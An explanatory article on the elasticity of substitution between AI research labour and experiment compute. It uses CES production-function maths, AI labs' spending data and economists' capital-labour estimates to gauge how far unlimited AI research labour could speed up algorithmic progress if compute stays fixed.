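# The elasticity of substitution between AI research labour and experiment compute

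## How researchers and experiments combine in a production function

The elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI research labour and experiment compute measures how easily AI developers can replace one of these inputs with the other. Research labour is the cognitive work of AI research, whether people or AI systems do it, and experiment compute is the computing power used to run experiments. A laboratory short of chips can make up for the shortage with more research labour if σ is high, but mostly cannot if σ is low. With σ near 0.5, even unlimited labour would speed up research by only a small factor if experiment compute stayed the same.

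The elasticity of substitution matters mainly in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve algorithms, without any added hardware. Such systems could multiply research labour many times over in a short period, but they would still have to share the existing chips.

### Thinking and testing

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a development cycle that runs from formulating research questions and designing experiments to implementing, testing and refining new systems. The experiments are usually training runs. Researchers change one thing about a model, such as its architecture or its mix of training data, train one version with the change and one without, and compare the results. If the change helps, they repeat the comparison with larger models to see whether it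 still helps. This process uses labour to choose the change, write the code and interpret the results, and compute to train the models.

Researchers and compute can partly substitute for each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists ways a laboratory with abundant labour could get more out of its chips: run experiments at smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early, design each one better, find better ideas to test, and optimise every layer of the software. Compute can also replace some of researchers' work. A laboratory with many chips and few researchers can use automated search to try thousands of architectures, or test every idea at full scale instead of using small runs to choose among them.

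How far researchers can substitute for experiment compute is disputed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the case for each side: researchers can run fewer experiments if they design and select them carefully, but ideas must eventually be tested, and the tests may require a lot of compute. Much depends on whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, which Josephson, in a guest essay for the research group Epoch AI, treats as a crux of the debate. If they don't, small experiments are a poor guide, and extra researchers can save compute only by predicting large-scale results without running the experiments.

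### Which compute counts

Experiment compute is only one use of a company's chips. Some chips do the final training runs that produce the models the company releases. Preparatory "derisking runs", which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimates of final training, count as experiments. Other chips serve customers, and others run the AI systems that write code or analyse results for the researchers. This last use is a form of inference, the running of a model after its training, and it supplies research labour. The chips involved should therefore be counted as labour, even though they may sit in the same data centre as the experiments.

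Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also separate experiment, inference and training compute. They cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The statement gives no starting level, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what any laboratory spends on inference for research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 5 to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Many chips can do either job, so a company can increase its research labour by moving chips from experiments to AI researchers, but this reduces its experiment compute.

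Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Not all of the remaining spending is on experiments, because it also pays for synthetic training data and for models that the companies never release. Experiments' share of spending also overstates their share of the computing done, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failed job, than during a final training run.

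### Elasticity and the elasticity of substitution

An elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes. The elasticity of research output with respect to compute is the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more compute yields 0.6% more output, the elasticity is 0.6.

The elasticity of substitution, sigma, measures how much the mix of inputs changes when their relative price changes. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, sigma is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its compute per researcher to produce the same amount of research at the lowest cost. The effect compounds over larger changes. If labour doubles in price relative to compute, compute per researcher does not change at a sigma of 0, rises by about 41% at 0.5, doubles at 1 and quadruples at 2.

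Inputs are complements when sigma is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1 (economists often say "gross complements" and "gross substitutes"). The everyday sense of "complement" is looser and can include inputs with a sigma above 1. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show for capital and labour that, under standard assumptions, more of one input makes the other more productive, except in the limiting case of perfect substitutes, where it has no effect. So more compute can make each researcher more productive at a sigma of 2 as well as at 0.5. The scarcer input limits total output more severely when the inputs are complements.

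### The CES formula

To turn sigma into predictions, economists need a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The usual choice in this debate is the function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, in which sigma is the same at every mix:

F = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is experiment compute and L is research labour, measured in equivalent researchers so that people and AI systems can be added together. Compute and labour combine to produce research effort, F, which drives improvements in algorithms. The compute weight a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent rho (ρ) expresses sigma in a form more convenient for algebra, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Rho is negative when compute and labour are complements and positive when they are substitutes. Notation varies between authors.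 Whitfill and Wu write the compute weight as gamma, Forethought writes it as alpha, and Cunningham and colleagues use K for inference compute and E for experiments.

The formula reduces to familiar forms at particular values of sigma. The last two columns below show research effort, which starts at 1, after labour doubles or rises tenfold, with compute held at 1 and a set to 0.5.

| Sigma | Rho | Research effort F | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 |
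|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | the smaller of K and L | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1/(a/K + (1 − a)/L) | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0 | K^a × L^(1 − a) | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (a√K + (1 − a)√L)² | 1.46 | 4.33 |
| ∞ | 1 | aK + (1 − a)L | 1.50 | 5.50 |

When sigma is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, and extra labour is useless without extra compute. When sigma is infinite, they are perfect substitutes, and their contributions add up. When sigma is exactly 1, the function is called Cobb-Douglas. The general formula is undefined there because it would require dividing by zero, but its limit exists. For rho close to zero, K^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ ln K, and likewise for L. Substituting both approximations and taking logarithms gives ln F = a ln K + (1 − a) ln L, which is the expression in the table.

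When the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the production function is a weighted harmonic mean of labour and compute. Suppose a piece of research takes one year, with experiments filling a fraction a of the year and thinking filling the rest, and the two cannot overlap. With K times the compute, the experiments take a/K years, and with L times the labour, the thinking takes (1 − a)/L years. The total time is a/K + (1 − a)/L years, and the pace of research is 1 divided by that. If a is one half and labour doubles, the research takes nine months instead of twelve, so the pace rises by one third. Real research doesn't divide so neatly, but the example shows why speeding up only the thinking brings diminishing gains.

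The table also shows why sigma is hard to estimate from small changes. When labour doubles, output rises by a factor of 1.33 if sigma is 0.5 and 1.50 under perfect substitution, a difference that ordinary noise in the data could hide. With ten times the labour, output is three times as high under perfect substitution as with a sigma of 0.5. The formula can be applied to any quantity of labour, but that does not mean it is accurate for all of them. Forethought remarks that economists favour the CES form more for its convenient theoretical properties than for its empirical support.

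### Units, weights and spending shares

The weight a depends on the units chosen for the inputs, except in the Cobb-Douglas case. A study that counted compute in chips would otherwise get a different weight for the same laboratory than one that counted it in arithmetic operations. Normalisation solves this by setting K, L and F all equal to 1 today and measuring later quantities as multiples of today's. An L of 10 then means ten times the present research labour. The formula allows this at any sigma, since a + (1 − a) = 1 and 1 raised to any power is 1.

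With these units the weight acquires a direct interpretation. The elasticity of research effort with respect to compute works out as

aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

which equals a when K and L are both 1. So a is the percentage gain in research effort today from 1% more experiment compute, and 1 − a is the gain from 1% more labour.

Spending data can reveal this elasticity if laboratories minimise their costs. Suppose that a laboratory spends $2 on experiment compute for every $1 on research labour. If the last dollar of compute bought more research than the last dollar of labour, the laboratory would move money from labour to compute until the last dollar of each bought the same amount. At that point 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more labour, so it must also yield twice as much extra research, and the elasticity for compute is twice that for labour. Under constant returns to scale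 the two elasticities sum to 1, so they are 2/3 for compute and 1/3 for labour, the same as the shares of spending. Cunningham and colleagues prove the result for any number of inputs.

The same reasoning links the formula to the definition of sigma. Write w for the price of labour and r for the price of compute. Equalising what the last dollar buys gives

K/L = [a/(1 − a) × w/r]^σ

so a 1% rise in w/r raises the ratio of compute to labour by sigma percent. Whitfill and Wu take logarithms of this equation and use it to estimate sigma from the choices of AI companies.

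The weight is uncertain. Forethought assumes 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that researcher salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a higher weight on compute, though that cost covers final training as well as experiments. Epoch AI, working from projections reported by the news site The Information, notes that OpenAI's research compute costs for 2024 were reported as $3 billion of "compute to train models" and $1 billion of "research compute amortization". These figures don't establish the weight either, because compute's share of research spending depends heavily on how much of the $3 billion went to experiments.

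Laboratories also may not minimise costs. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are still informative in that case, because they reflect what the laboratory believes each input is worth. If a chip shortage prevents a laboratory from buying all the compute it wants at the going price, the last unit it buys is worth more than it costs, so compute's share of spending understates its output elasticity.

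Even a perfectly measured weight describes only the present mix of labour and compute. If sigma and the weight are both 0.5, raising labour tenfold with compute unchanged reduces the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour from 0.5 to about 0.09, so a further 1% of labour adds less than 0.1% to research effort. In the Cobb-Douglas case the elasticity would still be 0.5. Today's spending shares therefore indicate how much a little more labour would help, while sigma determines how quickly that benefit shrinks as labour is added.

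### Two meanings of "constant returns"

The CES formula has constant returns to scale, so doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort. This is a convention rather than a substantive claim about research, because research effort is an index with no natural unit. Crowding and duplicated work are real problems in research, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that any tendency for larger research programmes to be less productive per unit of input can enter at a later step, where research effort turns into better algorithms.

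The return to research measures that later step. It is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency per percent of added research effort, where algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. With a return of 1, a lasting doubling of research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency relative to what it would otherwise have been. With a return of 0.5, the gain is about 41%. People sometimes call a return of exactly 1 "constant returns" too, but this is different from constant returns to scale. The production function assumes constant returns to scale, whereas researchers have to measure the return to research.

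During steady progress, one can estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of about 1, though they describe this calibration as very rough. The return doesn't measure how easily labour replaces compute, so a field could have a high return to research and still gain little from adding researchers without more compute.

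### The same letter for other pairs of inputs

Economists use sigma for any two inputs, and a value for one pair need not hold for another. The most common pair is capital and labour in the economy at large, where capital includes everything from machine tools to office buildings. Trammell and Korinek use the same CES formula for this pair and take its present elasticity to be no greater than 1. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing economies, applies sigma to AI capital and formal workers, with the caution that the best-known estimates concern traditional capital. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), both inputs are types of labour employed together in building AI: workers whose tasks AI can take over and workers whose skills complement it.

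A single model can require several elasticities of substitution. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) sets the elasticity between labour and AI capital at 2 in its baseline, and uses a separate elasticity between physical capital and the bundle of labour and AI capital. Whether AI raises or lowers wages in that model depends on both elasticities.

Within AI research, this sigma is most likely to be confused with the one between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses sigma in that second sense. In its model, an eightfold rise in code output raises overall productivity about 2.8-fold, and the result changes by no more than 3% as sigma goes from 0.5 to 2. It changes so little because two effects nearly cancel. When the two kinds of work are complements, researchers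 shift hours away from coding, so each remaining hour of coding must have sped up by more than eightfold to produce the observed code, but each unit of that speedup is also worth less. When the inputs are compute and labour, the result does depend on sigma, as the table above shows for a tenfold rise in labour, because researchers cannot turn their hours into chips the way they can move them from coding to other work.

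## What unlimited labour yields at an elasticity of 0.5

If a laboratory's experiment compute stays at today's level, K equals 1 and the production function becomes

F = [a + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As labour grows, only the second term in the brackets changes. When sigma is below 1, rho is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L rises. With unlimited labour only a remains in the brackets, and research effort approaches a^(1/ρ). Substituting (σ − 1)/σ for rho gives

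labour limit = (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The labour limit is the highest multiple of today's research effort that a laboratory can reach by adding labour alone. At a sigma of 0.5, the exponent is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the limit is 1/a. If compute and labour have equal weights, the limit is 2, so an infinite number of researchers would only double research effort.

The earlier example of a year-long research project gives the same answer. Even if the thinking takes no time, the experiments still take six months, so the laboratory finishes two projects a year instead of one. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster.

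Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce inputs in such a process "weak links". In their model of the whole economy, many tasks combine with a sigma below 1, and an infinite amount of any one task still gives finite output. Machines are abundant and human labour is scarce in that model, whereas labour becomes abundant in AI research with fixed compute.

Research effort has no finite limit when sigma is 1 or more. Above 1, rho is positive, so L^ρ grows without bound and research effort grows with it. Compute isn't necessary in this case. At a sigma of 2 with equal weights, a laboratory with no experiment compute would still produce a research effort of L/4. At a sigma of exactly 1, some compute is necessary, but research effort can still grow without limit if the amount of compute is fixed. With equal weights, research effort is the square root of labour,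 so a laboratory could reach 100 times today's effort with 10,000 times the labour.

The table shows research effort with equal weights and fixed compute. The middle column uses a sigma of 5/6 (about 0.83), which corresponds to a rho of −0.2.

| Research labour | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 0.83 | Sigma 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| × 10 | 1.82 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| × 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 |
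| × 1,000 | 2.00 | 10 | 32 |
| × 100,000 | 2.00 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit |

At a sigma of 0.5, nine times today's labour is enough to reach 90% of the limit. At 0.83, reaching 90% takes about 230 million times today's labour, so the limit of 32 there matters much less in practice than the table rows above it. Forethought concludes that values of sigma between 0.83 and 1 give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to overstate the similarity, since the table shows a threefold gap at 1,000 times today's labour and a sixteenfold gap at 100,000 times.

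Forethought objects that economists often estimate sigma from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion would raise labour by several orders of magnitude. This is a serious objection to any exact figure for the limit, but it has less force against the claim that gains would be small at a sigma of 0.5, because most of the slowdown occurs within the first tenfold increase in labour. The claim would fail only if sigma rose soon after labour left the range of the data.

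### How quickly extra labour stops helping

The marginal product of labour is the research effort gained per added unit of labour, where one unit is the whole of today's research labour. Differentiating the CES formula gives

marginal product of labour = (1 − a)(F/L)^(1/σ)

At a sigma of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the marginal product of labour is proportional to the square of effort per unit of labour. With equal weights, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.22 when labour doubles. At ten times today's labour it is 0.017, so an extra researcher adds about a thirtieth of what one adds today. At a hundred times, an extra researcher adds about 1/2,500 as much as today. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the marginal product would be a third of today's at ten times the labour and a tenth at a hundred times.

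Compute becomes more valuable as labour grows. Its marginal product is 0.5 today, 1.65 with ten times the labour, and 2 with unlimited labour, where an extra chip adds four times as much research as it does now. A laboratory with that much labour would pay far more for chips and almost nothing for more researchers.

At a sigma of 0.5, unlimited labour would multiply research effort by the inverse of compute's current output elasticity. After a tenfold increase in labour, compute's output elasticity is 0.91, so unlimited labour could raise research effort by only another 10%. If laboratories minimise costs, compute's share of research spending would rise towards 100% as research effort neared this limit, which could in principle be seen in their accounts.

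Something similar may have happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in the US private business sector rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. When sigma is below 1, the price of an increasingly abundant input falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks. These figures cover computers across the economy, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure sigma for AI research.

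### Compute's share of research spending

Besides sigma, the limit depends only on the compute weight. The next table gives the labour limit for several combinations of the two.

| Sigma | a = 1/3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.59 | a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (0.33) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1/2 (0.50) | 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 2/3 (0.67) | 9 | 4 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 5/6 (0.83) | 243 | 32 | 14 | 4.2 |
| 10/11 (0.91) | 59,049 | 1,024 | about 200 | 18 |
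| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the weight equals compute's share of research spending. As a starting point, OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Compute's share of that total is 0.59, which gives a limit of 1.7 at a sigma of 0.5.

Both numbers come from reporting by The Information, and neither exactly matches the quantity in the formula. The salary figure covers all of OpenAI's employees, and *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) notes that the cost breakdown it comes from leaves out pay in stock. The compute figure is one year's instalment of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumes this meant two years, which would put OpenAI's actual spending on research compute in 2024 at $2 billion.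 If that is the right number to compare with a year's salaries, compute's share rises to 0.74 and the limit falls to 1.35. Counting the experiments within OpenAI's $3 billion of training compute would raise the share further.

Counting stock pay lowers compute's share. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that in 2025 OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on research and development compute and $4.6 billion on research and development staff, including stock, which puts compute's share at 0.64. The staff figure is uncertain because it assumes that 60% of all staff pay went to research and development. On that assumption, $3.6 billion of it is stock, out of the $6 billion in stock that OpenAI awarded employees that year. Counting only cash pay would have put compute's share near 0.9, so the 2024 salary figure probably understates the cost of labour badly.

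The spending breakdowns for other companies come from Epoch AI, which used the documents MiniMax and Z.ai published before their stock market listings, and press reports about Anthropic. The table below gives compute's share of the two costs shown and the labour limit that share implies at a sigma of 0.5.

| Company and period | Compute | Staff | Compute's share | Labour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
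| OpenAI, 2024, as reported | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI, 2024, with Epoch AI's adjustment | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.3 billion | $4.6 billion | 0.64 | 1.55 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least 0.59 | at most 1.7 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 0.72 | 1.4 |

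Anthropic's row gives only a bound because the $2.9 billion includes other expenses that Epoch AI could not separate from staff costs. The compute estimate looks reasonable in total. Adding the $2.7 billion for serving customers brings it to $6.8 billion, close to the $7.3 billion that Anthropic recorded for compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

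OpenAI's audited accounts provide another check. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports research and development costs of $19.18 billion for 2025, well above the roughly $15 billion Sevilla and colleagues had estimated. Of this, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was most likely for training models. If all of the Microsoft payments bought compute and the rest paid for research labour, compute's share would be 0.55 and the limit would be 1.8. The true share is probably higher, because the rest also paid for data and may have paid for compute from other suppliers.

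The compute figures in the table's later rows still need two corrections, because they include final training runs and any chips that run AI researchers. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests subtracting about a tenth for final training. If AI researchers used another tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, and that cost were counted as labour, the two corrections together would lower compute's share from 0.64 to 0.55. But the Chinese companies' staff costs cover all employees, so compute's share of their research spending may be higher than the table shows.

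At a sigma of 0.5, the exact share matters little, since any share between 0.55 and 0.75 puts the limit between 1.3 and 1.8. At a sigma of 0.83, the same range gives limits from about 4 to 20. Forethought treats the weight as less important than rho, but its limit of about 30 at this sigma depends on its assumed weight of 0.5. With OpenAI's estimated share for 2025, 0.64, the limit would be 9. The weight also affects the sigma one can infer from a judgement about plausible limits. Forethought finds a limit below 30 hard to believe, but a limit of 32 implies a sigma of 0.83 if the weight is 0.5 and 0.89 if it is 0.64.

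### More chips, crowded research and better researchers

Because the formula has constant returns to scale, the limit rises in proportion to experiment compute. Once labour is unlimited, doubling it adds nothing, so the gain from doubling both inputs must come entirely from compute. With K times today's compute, the limit is

K × (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ))

At a sigma of 0.5 with equal weights, an unlimited supply of researchers with fixed compute could at most double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that laboratories' research staff and experiment compute have each been roughly tripling every year. If both continued to grow at that rate, research effort would double in less than eight months and triple within a year. The growth in compute would also raise the limit within that year, from 2 to 6 times today's research effort.

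Because the limit is proportional to experiment compute, taking chips from experiments to run AI researchers can slow research. A laboratory with ten times today's labour has a research effort of 1.82, and its limit is 2. If it moved a tenth of its experiment compute to AI researchers, the limit would fall to 1.8, so its research would slow no matter how many AI researchers the chips could run.

Duplicated work can lower the maximum pace of progress further. In the model of innovation that Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to research input raised to a power, lambda (λ). If lambda is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the pace, for example because teams working in parallel test the same ideas. The maximum pace, as a multiple of today's, is then the labour limit raised to the power lambda.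 With an illustrative lambda of 0.5, a labour limit of 2 gives a maximum pace 1.4 times today's, and a limit of 32 gives 5.7 times.

This holds if the penalty applies to all research effort, including experiments. If crowding affects only labour, L^λ replaces L in the CES formula. The limit stays at 2 because L^λ still grows without bound as labour increases, but the laboratory approaches it more slowly. With λ = 0.5, it would need 81 times today's labour to reach 90% of the limit, instead of nine times.

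Smarter or faster researchers face the same limit if their only effect is to supply more labour. Cunningham and colleagues consider a formula in which the effective number of AI researchers equals the amount of inference compute multiplied by C^γ, where C is the AI system's capability and γ sets how much capability counts relative to numbers. They measure C with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates AI models on a single scale, and older estimates imply a γ of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At those values of γ, that gain multiplies the effective number of researchers by 11 to 120.

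That is a wide range, but at a sigma of 0.5 it hardly affects the result. If AI systems did all the research labour and the weights were equal, an 11-fold increase in labour would raise research effort to 1.83 times its starting level, and a 120-fold increase would raise it to 1.98 times. A forecaster who is confident that sigma is 0.5 therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of how much labour AI systems will supply.

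Better researchers may not be equivalent to more labour. Forethought points out that economic estimates of sigma come from workplaces with more or fewer workers, not from workers who become smarter or think faster. It expects compute to limit the gains from those improvements less than it limits the gains from adding workers. The case seems stronger for intelligence than for speed. A researcher who thinks faster shortens only the thinking half of the year in the earlier example, whereas a smarter one might also learn as much from fewer experiments and so get more out of the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues regard the right formula as an open question because it depends on returns to intelligence, which nobody understands well.

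### A limit on pace

The labour limit restricts the pace of progress but not how capable AI systems can eventually become. If the limit is 2 and there is no penalty for parallel work, whatever a laboratory could achieve in ten years with today's researchers and chips would take at least five years with unlimited labour.

People debating this have sometimes confused a limit on the speed of progress with a limit on how far algorithms improve. In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argued that a sigma of 0.7 would make a software-driven takeoff fizzle out after less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency. Forethought was unsure where the tenfold figure came from, and reconstructed the argument as a limit on speed of about 6. The exact formula gives 5, because Forethought used a rho of −0.4 instead of the −0.43 that corresponds to a sigma of 0.7. How far algorithms would improve before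 progress slowed also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, so it can't be worked out from the limit on speed alone.

The limit compares two laboratories with the same algorithms, one with today's research effort and one with unlimited labour. It does not guarantee that progress will stay at twice this year's rate. The sceptic in Forethought's account of the debate argues that finding new ideas takes more and more experiments, so progress must slow once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as they can. At a limit of 2, if each further percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency came to take more than twice the research effort it takes now, a laboratory with unlimited labour and fixed compute would progress more slowly than laboratories do today.

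## Why economists' estimates suggest a value near 0.5

The case for a sigma near 0.5 began with studies of other industries. Economists have estimated for decades how easily firms replace workers with machines and buildings, and forecasters of AI progress used these estimates because they had no good estimate for AI research. In these studies, K in the CES formula is physical capital and L is ordinary labour.

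### Wages and machines in US factories

The best-known estimate in the AI debate comes from US manufacturing. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) explains why sigma is hard to measure. Ideally, economists would observe how much capital per worker firms add when wages rise. But technology changes at the same time as wages, and new machines can change the mix of capital and labour regardless of the wage. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and marginal products over time are not enough to identify sigma. Economists also need differences in wages or capital prices that are unrelated to technology.

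Oberfield and Raval compare plants in the same industry that pay different wages because they are in different local labour markets. Their data come from the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants. If machines cost the same everywhere, labour is more expensive relative to capital for plants in high-wage areas. They regress the logarithm of each plant's ratio of capital costs to labour costs on the logarithm of the local wage, and the slope equals σ − 1. If σ is 0.5, plants facing 10% higher wages use about 5% more capital per worker. Because wages rise by more than capital per worker, the ratio of capital costs to labour costs is about 5% lower. If σ is 1, the ratio does not vary with the local wage.

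For single plants, this method gives a sigma between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the year. High local wages might reflect better technology or unmeasured skill, which would push the estimate towards 1, so Oberfield and Raval also use only the wage differences that they can trace to other causes, such as a pleasant climate that makes people accept lower pay. The estimates then range from about 0.3 to 0.6. Comparing plants within the same firm gives 0.55 to 0.65, though this may be too high because some firms pay similar wages everywhere.

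A whole industry can substitute more easily than a single plant. When wages rise, plants that rely heavily on machines gain a cost advantage, and customers switch to their products. In the simplest version of the model,

σ (industry) = (1 − χ) × σ (plant) + χε

where ε measures how strongly customers respond to prices, and χ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much plants differ in capital's share of their costs. Plants within an industry turn out to be fairly similar, with χ around 0.1. With a plant-level sigma of 0.4 and a customer response of 3, the formula gives 0.66.

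The full calculation, which also includes materials and shifts between industries, gives a sigma of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing. When all the components can vary by year, the estimate falls from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. If plants can also open and close in response to wages, the average bounds are 0.35 and 0.65. The 0.7 cited in the AI debate comes from a 2014 version of the study, so the published results suggest somewhat stronger complementarity.

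### Publication bias and the average estimate

Manufacturing is only one part of the economy, and estimates from other studies vary widely. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run sigma for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87. It finds that the estimates differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about how technology changes.

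Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of sigma from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the commonly assumed value of 1, but they found strong publication bias, meaning that researchers were more likely to report some results than others. Without such bias, estimates should not rise with their standard errors, because an imprecise study is as likely to come out too low as too high. In this literature they do rise, as one would expect if researchers preferred positive, statistically significant results. An imprecise estimate has to be large to be significant, so the low ones go unreported.

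Correcting for this bias reduces the average to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies that used what they consider the best methods, which lowered their estimate of sigma to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.6. Comparing industries rather than countries and using data on firms' demand for capital as well as labour are together enough to produce this lower figure. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that other economists might define the best methods differently, so 0.3 depends more on judgement than 0.5 does.

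The next table shows what each estimate would mean for AI research if research labour and experiment compute had the same sigma as labour and capital. The limits assume equal weights.

| Estimate for capital and labour | Sigma | Labour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval, 2014 version | 0.7 | 5 |
| Oberfield and Raval, published version | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2 to 5 |
| Knoblach and colleagues, long-run US range | 0.45 to 0.87 | 1.8 to about 100 |
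| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected average | 0.9 | 512 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gechert and colleagues, best methods | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The correction for publication bias alone reduces the limit from 512 to 2. Both surveys reject a sigma of 1, so the evidence that capital and labour are complements is fairly strong. The evidence for 0.5 in particular is weaker, because that value is near the bottom of the long-run US range.

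Forethought reports that economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, but doesn't say where the range comes from. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), these values give σ between 1/2.2 = 0.45 and 1/1.15 = 0.87, the same range that Knoblach and colleagues found. Forethought's range is therefore probably for the US economy as a whole, with studies of individual industries considered separately.

### Epoch AI's argument by analogy

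Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* applies these estimates to a software-driven takeoff. Epoch AI's earlier work had suggested that such a takeoff was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input to research, but the post argues that research also needs data from experiments. In AI, experiment compute and software efficiency were both growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other fields of software, which suggests that experiments matter. Epoch AI acknowledges that this coincidence doesn't show how easily researchers' effort could replace experiments.

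To fill that gap, the post draws on the rest of the economy, where inputs are often complements. It cites Oberfield and Raval's elasticity estimate of 0.7 and uses it to argue that a software-driven takeoff would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

With equal weights and a sigma of 0.7, a laboratory with unlimited labour could progress at most five times as fast as today. How much its algorithms could improve before progress slowed to today's pace also depends on the return to research. If the return is 1, algorithms five times as efficient as today's take five times the research effort to improve at today's percentage rate, so the laboratory would be back at today's pace after a fivefold improvement. With a return of 1.4, this would happen just short of a tenfold improvement.

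Epoch AI's claim is therefore plausible if "fizzle out" means returning to the present pace and the return to research is no higher than about 1.4. The claim also depends on the compute weight. If that weight is 0.64, OpenAI's estimated compute share for 2025, a sigma of 0.7 gives a limit of only 2.8, so the acceleration would end sooner.

### What earlier takeoff models assumed

Two models that forecast the effects of AI automation also use elasticities below 1, but for different pairs of inputs. One is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson developed before he wrote Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks. It estimates how long AI would take to go from automating part of the economy to automating all of it. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate CES functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour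 and effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms).

In this model, tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back output. They include work that still needs people and work that needs equipment, such as running experiments. Davidson chose elasticities that make physical infrastructure a much tighter constraint on goods and services than on research. He reasoned that billions of copies of the smartest minds, thinking at 100 times human speed, could speed up research far more than they could increase the supply of goods and services with existing technology. He therefore based his parameters for research on a judgement about what abundant thinking could achieve rather than on factory data.

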